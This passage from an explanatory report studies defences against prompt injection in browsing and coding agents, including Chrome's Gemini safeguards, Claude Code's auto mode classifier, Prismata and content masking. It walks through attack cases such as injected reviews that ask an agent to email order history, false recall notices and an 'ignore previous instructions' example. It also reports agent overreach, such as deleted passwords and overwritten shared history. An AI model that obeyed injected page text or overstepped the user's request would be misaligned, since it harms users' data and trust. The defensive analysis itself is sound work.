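A planted memory needn't contain an instruction. Roesner and Kohlbrenner imagine a user who visits a fake bank site. The agent may well recognise the site as fake at the time, but when the user asks for the bank's phone number weeks later, it finds the false number in its chat history with no sign of where it came from. The researchers didn't carry out this attack, but they found that Comet could combine facts from pages visited in earlier chats.

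### Late verdicts and combined steps

A correct review can come too late to help. If an agent emails a user's order history to a stranger, an audit that finds the email indefensible the next morning can't undo the disclosure. On Reddit, by contrast, a moderator can usually restore a wrongly removed post. Even in the communities that met O'Herlihy and Català's proposed standard for automation, about 2.7% of decisions were indefensible. That rate is probably acceptable for a forum if users can appeal, but it is too high for an agent that makes payments. An audit also couldn't have recovered the passwords that Claude Code deleted.

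Checking before the action avoids this delay, but only for facts already in the record. An agent might buy the £24 cartridge after a correct check and not open the maker's recall list until the next day. Whether the purchase did lasting harm then depends on the shop's returns policy.

Steps that are each acceptable can also be harmful together, as in the leaks that Wang, Chen and colleagues measured. The user had asked for both the work on the private page and the later task on the other site, so a check that ignores the sequence of steps could approve each one.

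The same gap exists when different checks cover different tools. Zingrillo and colleagues tested attacks that moved an operation from a web request to a tool call, or the reverse. All 72 attacks succeeded when COBRA's shared limits were switched off. Memory can separate the parts of an attack even further. Yang and colleagues describe earlier research in which filters admitted individual notes that became harmful only when an agent retrieved them together.

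### When reviewing actions is enough

Even if a web page can't hurt anybody until someone acts on it, reviewing an agent's actions doesn't make page detection unnecessary. The user may act on a false answer from the agent, and false facts can make a harmful action look harmless to a reviewer.

But the objection holds for some tasks. Suppose an agent may only move a user's photos between folders, and the user can undo every move. A malicious caption might cause the agent to misfile some photos, but the agent can't do anything worse, whatever it comes to believe. When the permitted actions are few and reversible, limits on those actions can provide nearly all the protection, and an operator might reasonably skip the detector to avoid its false alarms.

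COBRA's results support this where limits can be strict. Zingrillo and colleagues also tested COBRA on 1,312 attacks from four existing benchmarks. None of the 1,259 attacks it was designed to stop succeeded, and the agent still completed 79% of users' tasks while under attack.

However, strict limits can make an agent less useful. On the new benchmark, COBRA kept 97% of the task performance of a plan-first agent without limits, but planning first itself reduces performance. Foerster and colleagues found that their plan-first design kept at most 57% of leading models' performance on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. Shopping, research and email also give an agent many choices, some of them irreversible. The objection is weakest for these tasks, which are the ones people most want a browsing agent to do.

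### Giving the reviewer the page

If a review fails because the reviewer trusts the record, letting the reviewer read the page and judge whether to believe it can help catch careless lies. The reviewer might notice that the shop still sells the "recalled" cartridge on another page, or that the notice appears in a customer's comment instead of the product details.

Reading the page doesn't help the reviewer when the page is consistent, because the reviewer then has the same evidence as the agent and no better way to tell a true recall from an invented one. It also exposes the reviewer to any instructions in the page. Foerster and colleagues criticize an earlier defense, AgentSentinel, for this reason, since an attacker could mislead its auditing model through the content that model examined.

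An attacker can also exploit vague rules. O'Herlihy and Català tested 77 moderation decisions with deceptive justifications, and 23 got past both of their defenses. They found that the hardest ones to catch cited real rules and stretched their meaning. An attacker might similarly push a browsing agent toward actions that the operator's rules neither clearly support nor clearly exclude, such as recommending the £24 cartridge when no rule covers recalls.

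The remedy works much better if the reviewer can get evidence that the page's writer doesn't control, such as the manufacturer's own recall list or, in the case of Zscaler's fake site, the genuine site. But someone has to decide which claims need checking against a second source, because checking every price and product description would take an agent far too long.

Knowing where information came from can also help, even when nobody can tell whether it is true. SOPGuard, the defense that Wang, Chen and colleagues propose, labels everything the agent reads with its origin and carries those labels over to whatever the agent writes. If the agent tries to enter labelled data on a different site, the user has to approve it. This prevented every cross-site leak in their tests and added about 2–6% to running time. It could interrupt users often, because many legitimate tasks move information between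 sites, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn that people stop paying attention to frequent permission requests. It also wouldn't affect Version B, where the false notice leaves the shop's page only in the agent's answer.

Having one model judge both whether the page is honest and whether the agent's action is justified may be convenient, but both judgments are still necessary.

### Relying on the filter alone

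The opposite proposal is to perfect the content detector and drop the review of actions. If no harmful text ever reached the agent, an attacker could not give it false information, influence its choices or corrupt its memory.

Developers don't expect to build a perfect filter for prompt injection. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as writing that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. A perfect filter would also have to recognise ordinary false claims, including those on a shop's page that only the owner knows are false.

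Even a perfect injection filter would not stop an agent from overreaching on ordinary tasks. Suppose that one task in 1,000 involves an injection and that half of these attacks would succeed without the filter. Over 100,000 tasks, the filter would prevent 50 bad outcomes. If the agent also overreached in 1% of ordinary tasks, about 1,000 cases of overreach would remain. These figures are invented, and a stolen password matters more than an unwanted phone call, but the example shows that most of the bad actions a review needs to catch could involve harmless pages.

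The proposal makes more sense for an agent that can only read public pages and answer questions. It has no accounts to misuse and almost no actions to review, so most of the remaining risk comes from what it reads. Detection also matters most when a user lets a page make the whole decision, because the review then has little basis for blocking any action.

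## How agents combine page detection and action review

Google and Anthropic have each described an agent with safeguards on both what it reads and what it does. Google's agent works in the Chrome browser, and Anthropic's, Claude Code, is a coding agent that edits a programmer's files, runs commands and fetches web pages. In both, the component that checks actions doesn't receive the raw text of web pages. The designs differ more in how they respond when a page appears to contain an attack.

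### Chrome

Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the safeguards around Gemini in Chrome. A planning model reads pages and proposes actions. Google has trained it on known attacks and uses a technique called spotlighting to make it prefer the user's instructions to anything on the page. Parker still considers the planner inherently vulnerable because it reads strangers' text, so Google has added several other checks. If the user asks for a cheap printer cartridge, a run might go like this:

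1. The planner proposes opening a shop's site. A model that receives no untrusted web content decides whether the site is relevant to the task. If the planner wrote the web address itself, a fixed rule allows only known public addresses, since an invented address could carry private data to the site's owner.
2. The page loads. A classifier checks it for prompt injection while the planner works on its next action.
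3. The planner proposes a click. Another model, the User Alignment Critic, receives metadata about the click and decides whether it serves the user's goal. If the critic rejects it, the planner gets feedback and tries again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.
4. If the classifier has flagged something on the page, Chrome doesn't carry out actions based on that content.
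5. If the step is sensitive, Chrome asks the user first.

Some of these confirmations are more dependable than others. The user must confirm before the agent opens any site on a fixed list, which includes banks and medical services. The agent also needs permission to sign in with a saved password, which the planner can't read directly. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause". Whether it pauses probably depends in part on a model identifying the step as important.

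In version A of the cartridge page, the critic should reject the email that would send the user's order history to a stranger, because the critic never reads the review containing that request. Clicks are harder to judge, since the metadata may include a button label written by a stranger. Parker claims only that web content can't poison the critic "directly".

Chrome's design also limits the damage from undetected attacks. For each task, it keeps one set of origins (roughly, sites) that the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. For example, an agent that collects ingredients from a recipe site and fills a basket at a grocer's needs to click and type only on the grocer's site. An attacker who took over the agent couldn't make it read the user's email or post data to an unrelated site. Chrome would also hide frames from unrelated origins, which would remove many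 advertisements from the planner's view.

However, the first version tracked only the writable set. This may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Gemini in Chrome could read a second site displayed inside a frame. Google may have added the reading limit since then.

Parker gives no error rates for the classifier, the critic or the confirmations. Google tests them with automated attacks and offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for breaking the security boundaries, but users can't learn from either practice how often attacks succeed.

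### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command and file change. Users approved 93% of these requests, and many users had probably stopped reading them closely. In auto mode, a classifier reviews these actions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier and a second safeguard, which examines what the agent reads.

When the agent fetches a web page, reads a file or runs a command, a probe scans the result for prompt injection before the agent receives it. If the result looks suspicious, the agent receives it along with a warning from the probe to treat it with caution and keep to what the user asked for.

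Some actions run without a check, including file searches and edits inside the user's project, which the user can review later. The rest, including shell commands and web fetches, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results or the agent's explanations. A fast first stage gives only a yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action, and leans towards blocking. If the answer is yes, a second stage reviews the same input with written reasoning and makes the final decision.

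Anthropic leaves out the tools' results because they can contain text written by strangers. If a web page tells the agent to send a file of passwords to an outside address, the classifier can recognise that the user never asked for this without seeing the page. Anthropic also leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. When Anthropic included both, the classifier became worse at catching overreach. When Anthropic left out the user's messages as well as the results and explanations, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

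This protection leaves the classifier, like PlanGuard's planner, without some relevant facts. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and prompts the user. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one extra attempt instead of ending the task.

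Anthropic published these error rates for the classifier:

| Test | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so it removes false alarms but also causes more misses. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

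In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier wrongly treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic later improved the classifier after Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, wrote synthetic attacks on it. Anthropic gave the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, without giving it text from web pages. Sending code to a repository that belongs to the user's team may be routine, but it may be a leak if anyone can read the repository. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and the gains included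 attacks that Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic.

Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend this to most of its other Claude apps.

### Browser attacks with and without safeguards

Claude Code's results may not carry over to a browser, where an agent acts by clicking on pages. In late 2025, Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

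| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The safeguards were classifiers that scanned all untrusted content and adjusted the model's behaviour when they detected an attack. The original classifiers hardly helped Opus 4.5, but the improved ones stopped about four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic had improved both the classifiers and how they influenced the model, so it isn't clear which change mattered more.

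Newer models depend less on safeguards. The Decoder reports an attack success rate of 3.7% for Claude Opus 5 without safeguards. Claude Sonnet 5's rate without them was lower, at 0.93%. Opus 5's rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios applies only with auto mode on. That result is also uncertain. If 2% of such attacks really worked, a test of 129 would still find none about 7% of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card.

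As models improve, it becomes harder to measure what safeguards add. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. The attacks aimed at irreversible harm, such as fraud or data theft. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But attacks rarely succeeded even with permission checks switched off, so auto mode had little left to prevent. Without the checks, the average success rate was 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720.

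The same test is more informative about OpenAI's Codex, a rival coding agent with its own automated review. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% of the time under review. These figures don't show which company's agent is safer in a browser, because both used browser tools that Trajectory Labs had built, without the safeguards in the companies' own extensions. The test also used a fixed set of attacks optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who adapted to the newer models might do better.

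Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and later in August passed on a security researcher's report of an attack that got past auto mode about 80% of the time.

### Three responses to a flag

When a detector flags a page, the system can withhold the page, pass it on with a warning, or let the agent read it and block the actions that follow from it.

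| Response | Example | Does the flagged text reach the model? | Likely cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the page | BrowseSafe | No | The agent loses the page and perhaps the task |
| Pass it on with a warning | Claude Code's auto mode | Yes | The agent may be too cautious |
| Let it in and block actions | Chrome | Yes | The agent can read the page but can't act on it |

Withholding the text is the only response that keeps it away from the model, so it also protects the agent's answers and memory. But it can interfere with tasks on harmless pages. In Chen and colleagues' test of BrowseSafe-Guard, the share of clean tasks the agent completed fell from about 98% to 91%. The agent also has to wait for the verdict before reading anything.

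A false alarm does less harm when it only triggers a warning, so the developer can set a lower threshold and catch more attacks. But the warning helps only if the model acts on it. Chen and colleagues found that models often followed injections they had flagged in a separate call. The agent had no warning in that test, so an explicit one should reduce how often it follows injections, and Anthropic's browser figures suggest that it can.

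Chrome saves time by running the classifier and the planner in parallel, so the planner may already have read the review in version A by the time the classifier flags it. Chrome can still stop the email to the stranger, but Parker doesn't describe removing the review from the planner's context afterwards. If the review stays there, it could influence what the agent tells the user or does on the next site. For example, if the review also claims that the £14 cartridge leaks, the agent could repeat this to the user without taking any action for Chrome to block.

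The three responses would also have different effects in version C if a detector wrongly flagged the shop's request for a printer's model number. An agent that never received the page would have to find another shop. An agent that received the page with a warning would probably recognise the request as harmless and carry on. In Chrome, the agent could read the prices but might be unable to type in the model number.

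An operator could withhold pages with very high scores and attach a warning to the doubtful ones. The most disruptive kind of false alarm, withholding a harmless page, would then happen only when the detector is most confident.

### When the same attack gets past both safeguards

Anthropic argues that its two layers "compound", because an injection has to get past the probe and then produce an action that the classifier accepts. This is a good reason to have both, but the chance of getting past both may be higher than the product of the two miss rates, because an attack that gets past one layer may also be more likely to get past the other.

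In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 attacks are crude, such as an order to ignore previous instructions and send passwords to a stranger. The other 100 are plausible, such as a polite request that fits the user's task. The detector misses 2% of the crude attacks and 60% of the plausible ones, while the action review misses 5% and 70%. Within each group, the two safeguards' errors are independent.

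| Kind of attack | Number | Missed by the detector | Missed by the review | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 900 | 18 | 45 | 0.9 |
| Plausible | 100 | 60 | 70 | 42 |
| All | 1,000 | 78 | 115 | 42.9 |

Overall, the detector misses 7.8% of attacks and the review misses 11.5%. Multiplying these gives 0.9%, but 4.3% of the attacks actually get past both, nearly five times as many. Let $d$ be the chance that the detector misses a particular attack, and $v$ the chance that the review misses it. Then

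$$\text{mean}(dv) = \text{mean}(d) \times \text{mean}(v) + \text{cov}(d, v).$$

The covariance is positive when attacks that are hard for one safeguard to catch are also hard for the other. In this example it is 3.4 percentage points, which accounts for most of the 4.3%.

An operator who knows only the overall miss rates could badly overestimate how much protection the action review adds behind the detector. The review misses 11.5% of all attacks but 55% of those that the detector has already missed. Testers can measure the second rate, which is the relevant one here, by running the review on attacks that got past the detector.

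In this example, improving the detector helps more against plausible attacks than crude ones. If it caught every crude attack, the share of attacks getting past both safeguards would fall only from 4.3% to 4.2%. If it missed 40% of plausible attacks instead of 60%, the share would fall to 2.9%. If attackers used only plausible attacks, 42% would get through with the same safeguards.

Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with human approval provides some data on joint failure. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers also became less careful, rejecting about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

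Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only 6 of them. At their average rate, they would have rejected about 16, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Giving the two safeguards different information should reduce the number of attacks that both miss. Auto mode's classifier never reads the web page, so text that fools the probe can't fool the classifier directly. But the classifier can still allow a harmful action that looks like ordinary work. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions include a normal-looking setup step that runs a data-stealing program. A probe might not flag the instructions, and a classifier might then allow the step. Willison prefers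 to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

### Prismata

Some researchers have designed browsing agents that hide untrusted text without first deciding whether it contains an attack, so a well-written injection has no advantage over a crude one. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan et al., 2026) describes a system that removes the parts of a page the task doesn't need and disables buttons the agent has no reason to use.

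Prismata relies on the DOM, the tree of nested elements that browsers use to represent a page. A "Buy" button might be inside a product panel, which is inside the main part of the page. The chain of elements from the top of the tree down to the button is the button's critical path. A customer's review is normally on a different branch.

For the cartridge request, Prismata would work roughly as follows:

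1. A model that receives only the user's request decides which sources of content the task needs. It might keep the shop's own text and leave out customers' reviews and advertisements.
2. For each button, link and form field, another model receives the request and that element's critical path, and decides whether the task could require using the element. The link to a product should pass, and the button for changing a password should not.
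3. A third step labels the page from the top down. When it reaches a container called "customer reviews", it labels everything inside as user content without reading any of it.
4. A program removes the reviews and disables the buttons that are out of scope. If the agent tries to use a disabled element anyway, the program rejects the action.

Steps 2 and 3 each set a limit on what the agent may do with an element $e$, and the program applies the stricter limit:

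$$\text{cap}(e) = \min(\text{cap}_{\text{gate}}(e), \text{cap}_{\text{Biba}}(e)).$$

The name Biba comes from a 1977 security model that protects trusted data from less trusted sources. An attacker's text can influence the final limit on a button only if it is on the button's critical path and nothing above it indicates that a stranger wrote it. Otherwise, at least one of the two limits comes from a model that wasn't given the text.

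Villa and colleagues examined 5,664 web pages containing 90,408 pieces of untrusted content to find out how often this protection fails. Of those pieces, 1,086 (1.2%) had a button, link or other control beneath them in the tree, and all but 94 of these came after a warning sign such as a "Reviews" heading. Of the 94, 79 were ordinary links, which shouldn't change anything on a well-built site. That left 15 cases, or 0.017% of all the pieces. Language models did the labelling, so the counts are approximate. An attacker can also search for the exceptions, so a site with even one badly placed button may be at risk.

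Villa and colleagues tested Prismata on simulated websites with GPT-5.4 mini as the agent and three kinds of malicious pop-up. On average, Prismata reduced the share of attacks that got the agent to interact with the malicious content from 85.5% to 0.7%. The share of tasks the agent completed under attack rose from 4.5% to 23.0%. In a smaller test of adaptive attacks on 20 tasks, attack success rates fell from 65–100% to zero.

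When there was no attack, the agent completed 26.6% of its tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it, a relative drop of about one-ninth. For a set of 20 tasks, Prismata raised the cost of the models from $1.11 to $1.62 and multiplied the time spent on model requests by about two and a half. The cost and time would both be higher if Prismata didn't reuse its labels on pages with the same layout.

Pop-ups are probably an easy case for Prismata, because few tasks require reading an advertisement. If the user asks for the best-reviewed cartridge, the agent needs the reviews, so Prismata leaves them in but only lets the agent read them. The malicious review in version A therefore reaches the agent. The agent still couldn't use the site's messaging button to send the order history, since the task gives no reason to send a message. But a fake review praising a bad cartridge could work as well as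 it would without Prismata. Villa and colleagues treat fake reviews as a problem for the site's moderators, and they also leave out attacks that use images.

### Untrusted Content Masking

In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) hide untrusted text from the agent even when the task depends on it. A program covers each untrusted region with a placeholder that has a label such as "review" or "advertisement". To find out what a region contains, the agent sends a question to a separate model, which reads the hidden text. The agent has to specify in advance whether the answer should be yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or a choice from a fixed list. A program rejects any answer of the wrong type.

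For example, the agent could ask the second model for a review's star rating as a whole number. The malicious review in version A might cause that model to return 1 instead of 5, but a number can't contain an instruction to email anyone. The agent is still safe from injected instructions even if an attacker can make the second model return any answer of the right type, as Nikolić and colleagues assume. This guarantee holds only if every untrusted region is labeled correctly and the site's owner is honest.

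A false answer can still do harm. When an agent chooses between items that strangers wrote, such as two code repositories, an attacker could get it to pick the wrong one. Nikolić and colleagues limit this somewhat by using a fresh call for each region. A malicious review can then falsify only the answer about itself, so an attacker would need to control many reviews to change an average.

The researchers built ten websites and tested the system with three agents on 100 tasks across those sites. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without the system, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. About 15% of tasks cost less, perhaps because the placeholders removed clutter.

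The system had more trouble with GitLab, a real site for managing code. Its agents failed tasks that required free text from an untrusted region, such as explaining what new feature somebody had requested. Summarising reviews has the same problem. An agent could check for leaking ink and count the reviews that mention it, but it couldn't report a complaint that it hadn't anticipated.

Nikolić and colleagues recovered these tasks by letting the second model return text if the user approved it first. The system then depends on detection again, because the user has to recognise any injection. In Anthropic's study, testers approved most of the dangerous commands, which is a reason to doubt that users would recognise injections reliably, at least if the requests were frequent.

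Someone also has to label the untrusted regions. Three real websites needed 15–30 handwritten rules each. The researchers also had a language model write the rules from a copy of the page's structure with all the text removed, so that no injection could influence it. Compared with the handwritten labels, the model's rules missed no groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab. The agent would see every missed region, including any injection in it. *Secure-CUA* (2026), a later system that masks pages in a similar way, uses handwritten rules for each application.

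Neither Prismata nor Untrusted Content Masking would help with version B, where the shop's owner posts a false recall notice for the £14 cartridge. Both systems trust the owner's text, so the notice would reach the agent unchanged. On a marketplace, the notice might come from an independent seller, and either system could treat it as untrusted. But the agent needs information from the sellers to compare cartridges, so under Prismata it would still read the false notice. Under Untrusted Content Masking, it could ask whether the maker had recalled the cartridge and get the answer "yes".
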